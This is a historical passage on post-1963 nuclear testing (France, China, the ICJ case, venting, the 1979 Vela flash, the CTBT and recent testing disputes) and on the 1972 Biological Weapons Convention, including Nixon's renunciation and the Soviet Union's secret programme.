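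After Algeria became independent, France moved its testing to two atolls in French Polynesia. It carried out 46 atmospheric tests there between 1966 and 1974, including its first hydrogen bomb, of 2.6 megatons, in 1968. Crews hung most of the bombs from balloons 220 to 500 metres up, which limited local fallout. The wind usually carried the debris east over empty ocean, but after a test on 17 July 1974, rain brought debris down on Tahiti, 1,200 kilometres away, where most of the region's people lived.

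China had no bomb in 1963. It could in principle have started with underground tests, but those require deep shafts and instruments that work inside them, and China did not manage an underground test until 1969. The Soviet Union had also withdrawn its nuclear assistance a few years earlier, so Chinese leaders had little reason to accept a rule Moscow had just negotiated with the Americans. They called the treaty "a big fraud" and demanded the destruction of all nuclear weapons instead.

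China exploded 22 or 23 bombs in the atmosphere between 1964 and 1980, depending on the count. The largest had a yield of about four megatons. It is unclear how much radiation people nearby received. One set of estimates puts external exposure at 0.11 millisieverts at most in towns 400 to 800 kilometres downwind. A later study based on soil samples gives lifetime doses of 1.5 to 10 millisieverts from caesium-137 alone in part of the same province.

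After 1963, France and China, which had not signed the test ban, together released about 31 megatons in the atmosphere, or about 7% of the total from all countries. One Soviet bomb, tested in October 1961, was larger than all of their tests combined. The ban therefore delivered most of its health benefit even though neither country joined.

### Australia and New Zealand go to court

French fallout still reached people in the South Pacific, and their governments objected. In 1973 New Zealand sent a frigate to the edge of the test zone with a cabinet minister on board, and Peru broke off diplomatic relations with France. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, although Australia had hosted 12 British bomb tests in the 1950s.

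On 9 May 1973 Australia asked the International Court of Justice to declare that further atmospheric tests in the South Pacific would break international law, and to order France to stop. A week later the French ambassador wrote that the Court plainly had no jurisdiction. France appointed no lawyer, filed no defence and stayed away from the hearings (*Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)*, 1974).

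On 22 June the Court issued an interim order for France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia while the case was pending. France held a series of tests that July and August. In January 1974 it withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, which protected it from similar future suits. It held another series of tests from June to September 1974.

France argued that the radioactive matter reaching Australia, 6,000 kilometres from the main test site, was so slight as to be negligible. The risk to any one Australian probably was negligible, but Casey-Maslen and colleagues estimate that fallout from all atmospheric tests will eventually cause at least two million cancer deaths. If the harm is proportional to explosive power, the French tests, which totalled about 10 megatons, account for some 45,000 of those deaths, spread around the world and over many generations. This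 figure, like Sakharov's, assumes that very small doses do proportionate harm. The total would be negligible only if the figure were too high by a very large factor.

The judges never ruled on that argument. On 8 June 1974 the office of the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be ready to move its testing underground after that summer's tests. Several ministers repeated the point. On 20 December the Court decided, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France to stop. Australia had therefore got what it wanted, so the Court had nothing left to decide. New Zealand's case ended the same way.

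The *Joint Dissenting Opinion* of four of the dissenting judges, including Onyeama and Dillard, denied that the claim had lost its object, because Australia had asked for a ruling that the tests were illegal as well as for an end to them. The objection matters for other globally imposed risks because the Court left open whether a state that has signed no test ban treaty may lawfully spread fallout over its neighbours. When France announced more underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case. The Court refused because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

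### What made them stop

The timing suggests that the lawsuit had some effect. In May 1973 a French minister told parliament that protests would not change the programme, and 13 months later France announced that it would move its tests underground. France had known how to test underground since 1961, so technical readiness alone cannot explain why it switched in 1974. But it completed every series it had planned, ignored the interim order, and gave up atmospheric tests only when it was ready to test in the rock beneath the atolls. The protests probably brought the change forward and made it harder to reverse, but France kept its weapons programme.

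China faced much less pressure. No country could bring a similar case against it, because it did not accept the Court's jurisdiction. China held its last atmospheric test in October 1980 and announced in 1986 that it would hold no more. By then it had been testing underground for years.

China stopped without facing a lawsuit, so the more convincing explanation is that France and China both stopped because they no longer considered atmospheric tests essential. Two cases can't establish this, and Chinese records on the decision are scarce.

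### Debris that crossed borders

Parties to the treaty could violate it even by testing underground, if radioactive debris crossed a border. The clause on debris, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, sets no minimum amount. Under a literal reading, a few detectable atoms outside the testing country's borders would be a violation.

Debris escapes when gas from an underground explosion forces its way up through cracks or a badly sealed shaft. Engineers call this venting. The best-known case is Baneberry, an American test in Nevada on 18 December 1970. The bomb lay hundreds of feet down, but the ground split open along a 315-foot fissure and a radioactive cloud rose 8,000 feet. Radiation contaminated 86 workers. The debris drifted into Canada, where the authorities detected it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013),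 a collection of declassified American documents.

UNSCEAR cites 32 underground tests in Nevada, about 4% of all American underground tests, that contaminated land outside the site. In many of those cases the debris may not have reached another country. The Soviet record is harder to establish. In January 1965 Soviet engineers used a nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan to dig a reservoir, and debris reached Japan. The American government asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government replied that the amount was insignificant.

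American officials kept recording what they called Soviet "technical violations", but the two governments soon stopped arguing about them in public. A State Department document in the National Security Archive collection describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". Both countries' tests were venting, so neither could easily accuse the other. Washington cared more than Moscow about keeping quiet, because publicity might have turned Americans against nuclear testing in general.

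The health effects of the leaks were trivial compared with those of the 1962 tests, and a government that insisted on strict compliance might have destroyed the treaty, so there is a good case that the superpowers were right to be lenient. The secrecy is harder to defend, because it kept people downwind from learning about the leaks, including people in countries that had joined the treaty to escape fallout. The secrecy also shows how much compliance depended on what the two strongest parties found convenient.

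The Pentagon ran a programme called NICE DOG to monitor France's tests in the Pacific. It wanted to follow French progress and to learn about the effects of nuclear weapons, which it could no longer study with its own atmospheric tests. Parties to the test ban treaty promise not to take part in forbidden explosions anywhere, and in 1972 State Department officials objected that the monitoring amounted to participation. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, overruled them.

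### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash over the far south of the Atlantic or Indian Ocean. The United States had built the Vela satellites to look for this signal, which a nuclear explosion in the air produces. After the first flash, the shock wave turns the surrounding air into a glowing, opaque shell that hides the fireball for a fraction of a second. The fireball shines out again as the shell thins.

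American scientists disagreed from the start about whether the flash was a nuclear test. Burr and Cohen (2016) report in *Israel's Nuclear Arsenal* that a panel sponsored by the CIA concluded it probably was. A larger White House panel thought a test unlikely. The satellite's two light sensors had given slightly different readings, and the panel suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and sunlight had reflected off the fragments. Aircraft sent to collect debris from a nuclear test found none.

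The White House panel's critics inside the government included Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency. He pointed to underwater sound recordings typical of a nuclear explosion at sea and called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations", according to the National Security Archive (2016). There was a political motive, since the chief suspect was Israel, possibly with help from South Africa, and President Jimmy Carter had brokered Israel's peace treaty with Egypt six months before the suspected test.

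The case for a test has become stronger since. In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright (2018) studied iodine-131 that a researcher had found in the thyroids of Australian sheep. Iodine-131 decays too quickly to have been left over from tests in earlier years. They found that it was consistent with the sheep grazing under a path that fallout from a small explosion in the southern Indian Ocean could have taken. They combined this with the double flash and declassified letters describing the underwater sounds. All three kinds of evidence point to a similar place and time, but the sound data are still classified, which leaves a gap in the argument.

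Most outside specialists now accept that the flash was a test. Leonard Weiss wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A double-flash from the past and Israel's nuclear arsenal* (2018) that nearly all independent observers deride the White House panel's conclusion. Burr and Cohen also favour a test but call the debate "somewhat inconclusive". Casey-Maslen and colleagues count the flash as a probable Israeli test in their worldwide total.

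Israel has never confirmed the attribution. If it is right, a party to the treaty secretly tested in the atmosphere, where violations were supposed to be easiest to detect. The earlier model of cheating assumes that detected cheats are punished. Here the satellite worked as intended, but no government has been punished in the 47 years since.

### The 1996 treaty and the return of the testing dispute

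After 1963, diplomats tried to gradually close the exception for underground tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit them to 150 kilotons. No full ban was adopted until after the Cold War. Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later* that negotiations began in Geneva in January 1994 and ended in August 1996 without the unanimous agreement that the conference's rules required. India was the main objector. Supporters instead took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September.

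President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999. Russia ratified it and then withdrew its ratification in 2023. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), a Russian newspaper article on the treaty's 30th anniversary. The treaty still needs ratification from nine states before it can take effect: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

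The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, but its monitoring network already operates. Its stations detect tremors, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. Inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force, and the major powers refrain from testing only under voluntary moratoriums.

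In late October 2025 President Donald Trump put that moratorium in doubt by ordering the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some listeners thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle the question. The energy secretary then said that the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin told his officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests.

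A return to full testing would probably help America's rivals more than it would help America. Experts interviewed for Defense News (Losey 2025, *Experts*) agreed that other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. The United States has data from more than a thousand tests and China from 45, so China would learn more from each new test.

Trump justified the order by claiming that Russia and China were already testing in secret. American officials had said since 2019 that Russia was probably carrying out very small nuclear explosions, which the 1996 treaty would forbid but which distant instruments can easily miss. In February 2026 a State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of a secret test in June 2020 and of muffling its explosions to hide them. China denied it. The organisation that runs the monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a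 nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test, though the network might miss a small, well-muffled one.

The argument over hidden underground cavities that troubled negotiators in 1959 has come back. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that American researchers set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise the kind of test that China allegedly conducts. Kommersant reports that the Russian government blames Washington for the treaty's failure to take effect.

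All these accusations concern underground tests. The last prominent threat to explode a bomb in the air came from North Korea, whose foreign minister suggested in 2017 that it might test a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific, but it has not done so. The United States and Russia remain bound by the 1963 treaty and would have to give three months' notice before leaving it. China never joined that treaty and has not ratified the 1996 one, so its most specific commitment is its own announcement of 1986. Such a public promise can be legally binding under the Court's reasoning in the French case.

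## How biological weapons were renounced in 1969 and banned in 1972

On 25 November 1969, before any treaty obliged the United States to give up biological weapons, President Richard Nixon announced that the country would renounce the use of "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate". He did not make this conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its military stockpile and kept only research on defences. The weapons programme he ended had just come to fruition after 25 years of work, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

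### The American review of 1969

The decision grew out of a scandal about chemical weapons. In March 1968 nerve gas from an army test drifted off the Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and killed thousands of sheep. Tucker and Mahan's 2009 case study, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, includes the accident among the events that led to the review. American forces' use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam added to the criticism.

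Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, expected the criticism to get worse. On 30 April 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, for an immediate review of both kinds of weapon. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001), a collection of declassified documents, shows that Kissinger's staff were equally convinced that a review was needed. Kissinger ordered the review on 28 May.

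The president's science advisers finished their own study that summer. According to Tucker and Mahan, they found biological weapons slow and unreliable, and redundant for a country with nuclear arms. They also warned that a germ released in war might mutate or settle in wild animals and keep infecting people after the fighting stopped. They recommended that the United States renounce the weapons, stop buying material for them and destroy its stocks. In October Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged Kissinger to accept this advice and publicise the decision widely.

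The U.S. State Department's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, written for a meeting on 30 October, set out the military case. A small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could predict the effects well or confine them to the target.

The officials' main argument was that biological weapons were poorly suited to retaliation. If an enemy secretly spread a disease, the United States might not recognise the outbreak as an attack, or might never learn who was responsible. Even if it identified the attacker, a counterattack with germs would take time to prepare and more time to make anyone ill. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would have done the damage before then. The officials concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Weapons that sickened people without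 killing them might help against a poorly equipped enemy, but only if the United States used them first.

The weapon stocks also decayed and had to be replaced regularly, which cost $800,000 a year for one crop disease alone. The officials called the political consequences of keeping a full arsenal "unacceptable". Their options ranged from keeping everything to keeping only defensive research. Laird's department recommended the latter, and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed.

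According to Tucker and Mahan, the Joint Chiefs gave way on biological weapons when the National Security Council met on 18 November. In 1963 they had made their support for the test ban conditional on a large programme of underground tests. They had less to lose in 1969, because the government kept its chemical weapons for retaliation and Nixon's order allowed research on offensive uses of germs where defence required it. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* gives a short account of the minutes, in which the meeting is mostly about chemical warfare. This suggests that giving up germs was the easier decision.

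Laird had wanted to separate chemical weapons from biological weapons from the start. He told his staff to stop using the abbreviation CBW, for chemical and biological warfare, because it combined two different programmes. Nixon's classified order, the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), begins by abolishing the term. The change allowed the United States to give up biological weapons without weakening the case for chemical ones.

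Nixon also expected political credit. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that the previous president, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved this. But Wampler points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs. It may not have seemed very important to them later.

In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had kept a stock of biological agents and toxins despite Nixon's order. The stock was tiny compared with a military arsenal, but the case shows that even a president may not know whether his own officials have complied, and a foreign government trying to check on them would have known much less.

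### Meselson and the "poor man's atomic bomb"

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been arguing against the American programme for years. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls spending the summer of 1963 at the government's new arms control agency. The agency asked him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe, a subject he knew nothing about. His boss, who was about to leave for Moscow to negotiate the test ban, let him choose another.

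Meselson visited Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the army's biological work. An officer there told him that germs would be cheaper than nuclear weapons for strategic attacks, meaning attacks on a whole country. Cross and Klotz, in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, tell the same story but date it to 1960. That cannot be right if Meselson was at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, because Kennedy created the agency after taking office in 1961.

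The officer had meant the low cost as an advantage, but Meselson thought it was the best reason to stop. Few countries could afford nuclear weapons, and this protected the United States. If American scientists developed a cheap weapon that could also kill whole populations, often called a "poor man's atomic bomb", they would be doing the hard early work for poorer states and showing them that it could succeed.

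American officials could consider germ weapons nearly useless and still want other countries to give them up. A state with thousands of nuclear warheads gains little from a second way to destroy cities, but a state with none might gain a great deal.

Meselson called his argument unbeatable, but the United States could not make germ weapons expensive by renouncing them. The National Security Council staff believed that virtually any industrial nation could produce them, so other countries did not need American help. Renunciation could at most slow the spread of know-how and stop the United States from advertising the weapons. Preventing other states from building them would require a treaty that those states obeyed.

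It is hard to say how much Meselson influenced Nixon. Meselson knew Kissinger well from Harvard, and they ran into each other at Boston airport after Nixon chose Kissinger as his adviser. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space. The list of letters in the Meselson Archive includes Kissinger's thank-you note for the book, dated 23 June 1969. Meselson says Kissinger later told him that the novel had made a big impression on the president, but the note does not confirm this.

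Cross and Klotz write that Meselson's argument convinced Nixon, but government documents suggest it played a smaller role. Laird had asked for the review, the science advisers and the State Department wanted much the same outcome as he did, and the staff summary relied much more on the weapons' poor military value than on their low price. Meselson probably made Kissinger more receptive to a conclusion that most of the government was already reaching.

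His influence is easier to see in the decision on toxins, which are poisons made by living things such as snakes or bacteria. Chemists can make some of them without the organism. Nixon's announcement had left unclear whether toxins counted as biological weapons, which the United States had given up, or chemical weapons, which it had kept. The American stock was small, and the Joint Chiefs thought only one of its toxins deserved further research, but they wanted to keep the option of toxin weapons. According to Meselson, Laird wanted to keep toxins made by chemists, while the State Department wanted to give up all toxins.

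In February 1970 Kissinger put the three choices to Nixon in Florida and recommended Laird's position. Meselson had written a paper for Kissinger in which he argued for giving up all toxins. Most of it was technical, but in a section on the president's authority and credibility he borrowed a question from a newspaper editorial: "How can the president renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism?" Nixon renounced every toxin, however it was made. Kissinger later told Meselson that only that section had mattered to the president.

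The editorial was not quite accurate, because Nixon had renounced only the first use of nerve gas and kept the stocks. A better reason for his choice was that a rule separating toxins made by chemists from those made by bacteria would have been hard to enforce, since it would be hard to tell which had made a toxin found on a battlefield. The story rests on Meselson's memory of what Kissinger told him, but it fits the rest of the record, which shows that Nixon cared about how the decision would look.

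### Did Nixon act because of the danger to other countries?

Nixon publicly described biological weapons as a risk imposed on the whole world. *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (Suresh, 2025) quotes him as saying that they had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and he also warned of "global epidemics". On this account, the United States gave up the weapons partly to protect other countries.

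This reason gets much less weight in the internal documents. The staff summary treats the difficulty of controlling the weapons' effects as a defect that made them less useful to the United States, and it doesn't discuss illness in neutral countries. Tucker and Mahan conclude that Nixon saw the question as a military and political calculation.

Most agents in the American arsenal also fit the warning poorly, because they spread badly from one person to another. An attack could have killed great numbers of people in the target area without starting an epidemic. Such agents were chosen for a military reason, since a contagious disease could come back to infect the attacker's own troops and civilians. Self-interest had therefore reduced the danger to other countries before Nixon made his decision.

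Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons is a rough test of his motives. Nerve gas is extremely deadly, but it does not reproduce or spread from person to person. If Nixon had cared most about cruelty, he would have had good reason to give up both kinds of weapon. He gave up only biological weapons, which were harder to control and less useful to him, so the comparison can't fully separate those two motives. But the documents contain much discussion of usefulness, and the weapons' limited usefulness was probably enough to decide the matter.

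The science advisers' warning to the government about mutation and wild animals is the best evidence on the other side, because it described a harm that could outlast a war and cross borders. The warning may have made Nixon's decision easier, but there is little sign that he would have kept the weapons without it.

The resulting treaty still covers risks imposed on every nation, because it bans contagious agents as well as non-contagious ones, including any that scientists might discover or create later. British diplomats had such discoveries in mind when they wrote the first draft. They warned in its preamble that growing scientific knowledge throughout the world would make the eventual use of biological weapons more likely.

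### The British draft

Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons before Nixon took office. In July 1968 Fred Mulley, the British disarmament minister, told the disarmament committee in Geneva that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 was inadequate. He wanted to ban biological weapons first because a chemical ban looked harder and governments agreed less about it. He followed this with a working paper on 6 August and a full draft treaty on 10 July 1969, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces.

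A week before Mulley presented the draft, the chief American delegate, James Leonard, told the committee that his government was "not clear in our own minds" about a treaty on biological weapons alone. The review settled the question, because a country could sign the British draft only if it gave up its arsenal and limited itself to defensive research. Nixon endorsed the draft's principles in his November announcement.

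The draft would have forbidden parties to use biological weapons in any circumstances. This went further than the Geneva Protocol, because many governments had joined it with reservations, often to keep a right to retaliate in kind. The draft would also have banned making or acquiring the weapons and any research aimed at producing them.

The British member of Parliament Greville Janner spoke of an "automatic" investigation by the UN secretary-general under the draft. But Kissinger told Nixon in the spring of 1971, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, that the draft had no on-site verification. The text supports both descriptions, because it treated two kinds of complaint differently and included no routine inspections.

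A state that believed someone had used germs against it could complain to the secretary-general. Britain also drafted a Security Council resolution that asked the secretary-general to be ready to investigate such complaints without delay. Once the Council had adopted it, no member could have vetoed a particular investigation.

Under the draft, a state that suspected another of secretly making weapons would have had to complain to the Security Council. The secretary-general would investigate only if the Council asked, so a permanent member could still have used its veto to protect itself or an ally. The parties would have promised to cooperate fully with any investigation, but the draft did not say whether investigators could enter a laboratory.

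Investigators of an alleged attack would mostly work in the victim's country, at its government's invitation. To find secret production, they would have to enter a country whose government wanted to keep them out. The British draft provided well for investigating attacks, but it would have done little about a hidden programme in the Soviet Union, which had a veto in the Security Council. The loss was therefore limited when negotiators removed the draft's automatic procedure.

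### Why the Soviet Union changed its position

In 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed their own draft of a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. Many non-aligned countries also favoured a joint approach. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, welcomed a memorandum from twelve of them at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, as the Geneva committee was called by then. Countries with neither weapon had reason to prefer a joint treaty, because the great powers might lose interest in giving up nerve gas once they had given up germ weapons, which they valued little. Later history partly supports this concern, since governments took another two decades to agree on a chemical weapons treaty.

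On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union reversed its position and presented a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. A week later, an official at the UN's Geneva office wrote to Meselson that the Eastern countries had adopted the American and British view (Meselson Archive, 1971). American officials had not expected the Soviet Union to move so far. Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon that the Soviets had given up a position with propaganda appeal in favor of serious negotiations.

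*Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, written on the day of the reversal, offered an explanation for it. Roshchin had hinted earlier that the Soviet government might change its position once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol. Nixon had promised to send the protocol to the Senate, and Guhin thought the Soviet government assumed that ratification would soon follow. The United States did not ratify it until 1975, largely because of a dispute about whether it banned tear gas and herbicides.

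Suresh gives a less generous explanation, that the Soviet government supported the ban without intending to comply with it. Soviet leaders' intentions in March 1971 are hard to know, and different parts of the government may have wanted different things. But the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons work that year, and an American disinformation effort may have encouraged it to. A treaty without inspections would do little to hinder that work, so Soviet diplomats could agree to it.

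The United States decided to negotiate from the Soviet draft, which contained most of the British ideas. On 5 August 1971 the two superpowers presented identical texts in Geneva. The UN General Assembly approved the final version on 16 December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, according to Tuzmukhamedov. The convention entered into force in 1975, after 22 governments, including the American, British and Soviet ones, had ratified it.

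### What the negotiators removed

The convention follows the British draft in many places, but it has weaker provisions on use, research and investigation.

| | British draft, July 1969 | Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the weapons | Banned in any circumstances | No separate ban; the preamble states the aim of preventing use |
| Research | Banned if aimed at producing weapons | No ban on research, but a ban on development |
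| Toxins | Not mentioned | Banned, however they are made |
| Existing stocks | Destroy or convert within three months | Destroy or convert within nine months |
| Complaint about an attack | The secretary-general investigates | The Security Council decides whether to investigate |
| Complaint about secret production | The Security Council decides whether to investigate | The Security Council decides whether to investigate |

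Britain tried hardest to keep the ban on use in the convention. The Soviet draft had left it out, and Rogers and Kissinger thought it unnecessary because a state that possesses no germ weapons cannot use any. The omission matters most when a state keeps weapons illegally and then claims a right under the Geneva Protocol to retaliate with them. The preamble gave Britain part of what it wanted, and the convention leaves the parties' duties under the protocol intact.

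In November 1971, Joseph Godber, a British Foreign Office minister, told Janner in Parliament that the compromise was the best available and that trying to restore the lost provisions could endanger the whole treaty (Hansard, 1971). The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) traces the promise of help for a state under attack to the British paper of 1968 and finds that this promise also vanished from the draft, then returned near the end of the talks.

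American officials had their own reason to worry about the research clause. When Nixon endorsed the British draft, his government still wanted to clarify its rules on biological research. People who design a vaccine or a detector need to know what an attacker might do, and some of the research that tells them also helps the attacker. Under the British wording, an experiment's legality would have depended on its aim, which outsiders can rarely check. Leaving out the clause gave defensive scientists more freedom but also made it easier to describe weapons research as defence.

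### What the convention requires

Article I, the convention's main prohibition, bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. Nixon's 1970 decision to renounce toxin weapons helped shape the article, which covers toxins whatever their origin or method of production.

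The article does not list forbidden germs. A hospital may keep a dangerous bacterium to test patients or prepare a vaccine, but a government that grows far more of it than any medical use requires breaks the treaty. This wording has lasted well because it covers agents that nobody knew about in 1972. It also makes violations harder to prove. Evidence of a nuclear explosion in the air is enough to show a breach of the test ban, but an investigator who finds a tank of bacteria still has to work out why it is there.

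Article V deals with doubts about compliance. The parties agree to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems, either directly or through international procedures within the UN. The article sets no deadline for an answer and does not oblige the accused state to admit visitors. Consultation can clear up a misunderstanding, but a government hiding a violation can attend the meeting and deny everything.

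If talking fails, Article VI allows a party to complain to the Security Council. The complaint must include all possible evidence, and the parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. According to the text published by Kenya's interior ministry (2024), the Council must then tell the parties the results. The parties must provide or support assistance to any party that asks for it, if the Council decides that a violation has put that party in danger.

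The procedure is hard to use against a secret programme. The best evidence would probably come from spies or defectors, and showing it to the Council could expose them. Cross and Klotz suggest that this is one reason governments have preferred to confront suspected violators privately. A state without good intelligence would need an investigation to find the evidence that the Council requires before ordering one. The accused state may also hold a veto, as the Soviet Union did.

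### Why Washington accepted a treaty it could not verify

The American government had insisted for years on inspections in the Soviet Union as a condition of a comprehensive nuclear test ban, but in 1971 it agreed to a total ban on biological weapons without inspections. Kissinger gave Nixon the reasons in a memorandum that spring.

He wrote that inspections could not work unless they were "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". Unlike a nuclear test, which causes a tremor that inspectors can investigate, germs in a sealed building give off no signal that distant instruments can detect. Inspectors would therefore have needed access to vaccine plants, military laboratories and perhaps universities. The United States did not want Soviet officials in its own facilities either, so Soviet secrecy only partly explains the lack of inspections.

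Kissinger also argued that biological weapons were of questionable use, and that the treaty would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted alone. He reported that all agencies considered the complaint procedures "the only attainable system and hence adequate" for these weapons. The lack of a better system does not make a weak one adequate, but it could be adequate if the weapons were of so little use that a violator would gain little.

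That claim matters a great deal in the earlier model of two rivals. If a weapon is worth 10 to its owner, a rival gains by cheating unless the chance of detection is at least 82%. If the weapon is worth only 2 and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 9%. A treaty could work with very little verification if every government thought as poorly of biological weapons as American officials did.

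But that was an American judgement, made by officials who felt their country's nuclear arsenal was enough. If Soviet planners valued the weapons at 10, they would still need to face an 82% chance of detection to be deterred, and the convention provided nothing close to that. Kissinger did not consider this possibility in his memorandum, although the National Security Council staff had admitted in 1969 that intelligence on foreign biological programmes was very limited.

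His argument about binding other countries is stronger. The United States had already decided to go without the weapons, so it gave up almost nothing more by signing, and it gained if the treaty led even one other government to abandon a programme or never start one. If the Soviet Union violated the treaty, it would have weapons it could have built legally without the treaty. On this reasoning, inspections would have been useful but were not worth losing the treaty over.

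The reasoning leaves out the danger of false confidence. Governments that trust a ban may spend less on defences and intelligence, and may be slower to recognise an attack or an accident. A state that cheats also benefits from its rivals' restraint. These dangers are hard to measure, and in 1971 they probably looked small next to the benefit of a treaty that most of the world would join.

Leonard, who negotiated the convention for the United States, called it a "gentleman's agreement", according to Cross and Klotz. American officials believed the Soviet Union would refuse on-site verification, so they did not expect anything stronger. Cross and Klotz add that it is easy to renounce a weapon with no practical value, and most governments seem to have thought biological weapons had none. The Soviet government signed the convention in April 1972 while its scientists were still working on the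 weapons.

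## How the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban in secret

The Red Army started the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a huge expansion of the programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the violation from 1975, when the convention took effect. That year, the Soviet government declared that it had no biological weapons.

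Milton Leitenberg, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, and Raymond Zilinskas, a specialist in biological weapons, published the fullest history of the programme in 2012. Russian archives on the subject are closed, so they relied heavily on interviews with about a dozen former weapons scientists, who knew their own institutes well but little about the leaders' reasons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that even senior managers lacked the clearance to learn how the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, made its decisions. The account of the 1971 decision is therefore a reconstruction, and Zilinskas dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1972.

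### Four branches, one of them in disguise

The Ministry of Defence ran the oldest branch. Its main institutes were in Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and it tested weapons on an island in the Aral Sea. The Ministry of Agriculture worked on diseases of livestock and crops. The Ministry of Health contributed research, partly through institutes that protected the public from plague. The government set up the fourth branch, Biopreparat, in 1973 or 1974 as an apparently civilian organisation for medical products, and used it to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

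Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities across the four branches. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives a similar figure, with five military sites and nearly 50 others. Leitenberg holds three small groups mainly responsible for keeping the programme going: senior members of the Academy of Sciences, a department of the general staff called the 15th Directorate, and the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw all Soviet weapons projects.

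Estimates of the staff vary widely. Wright (2001) puts Biopreparat's scientists and technicians at several thousand in *Vladimir Pasechnik*, an obituary of the first important defector. Other estimates give Biopreparat 30,000 to 40,000 employees and the whole programme up to 65,000. Part of the difference comes from whether one counts people who helped to run an institute without knowing its purpose, such as technicians who believed that it made vaccines. Vector, a Biopreparat institute in Siberia, employed 4,200 people, but only 30 of them had clearance to know that it was developing weapons, according to Leitenberg's slides for CISSM, a research centre at his university.

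At least seven or eight plants mainly provided spare capacity for a war. Leitenberg estimates that together they could have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving the order. In peacetime such a plant did not need to hold any illegal material, so even an inspector might have found only an oversized factory.

The programme was much weaker at delivering its weapons. Soviet bombers could not carry them to the United States, apart from Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of a long-range missile that could. He concludes that the targets must have been in Europe and China.

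### How the programme stayed hidden

Much of the equipment had both civilian and military uses, so satellite photographs of the buildings revealed little. About 15% of Biopreparat's work was civilian, and its managers could truthfully describe that work to the neighbours.

What staff at the institutes were told depended on their clearance. Those with the lowest clearance heard only about the civilian work. Those with more access heard that the institute was also working on biological defence, which the convention allows. Only a small group was officially told that the purpose was to make weapons. The secrecy can't have been perfect. Igor Domaradsky, who headed Biopreparat's research council, remarked that only an infant could have failed to understand what the work was for. But people who guessed had no safe way to say so, because the KGB, the Soviet security service, had two departments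 in every institute and controlled its documents and communications.

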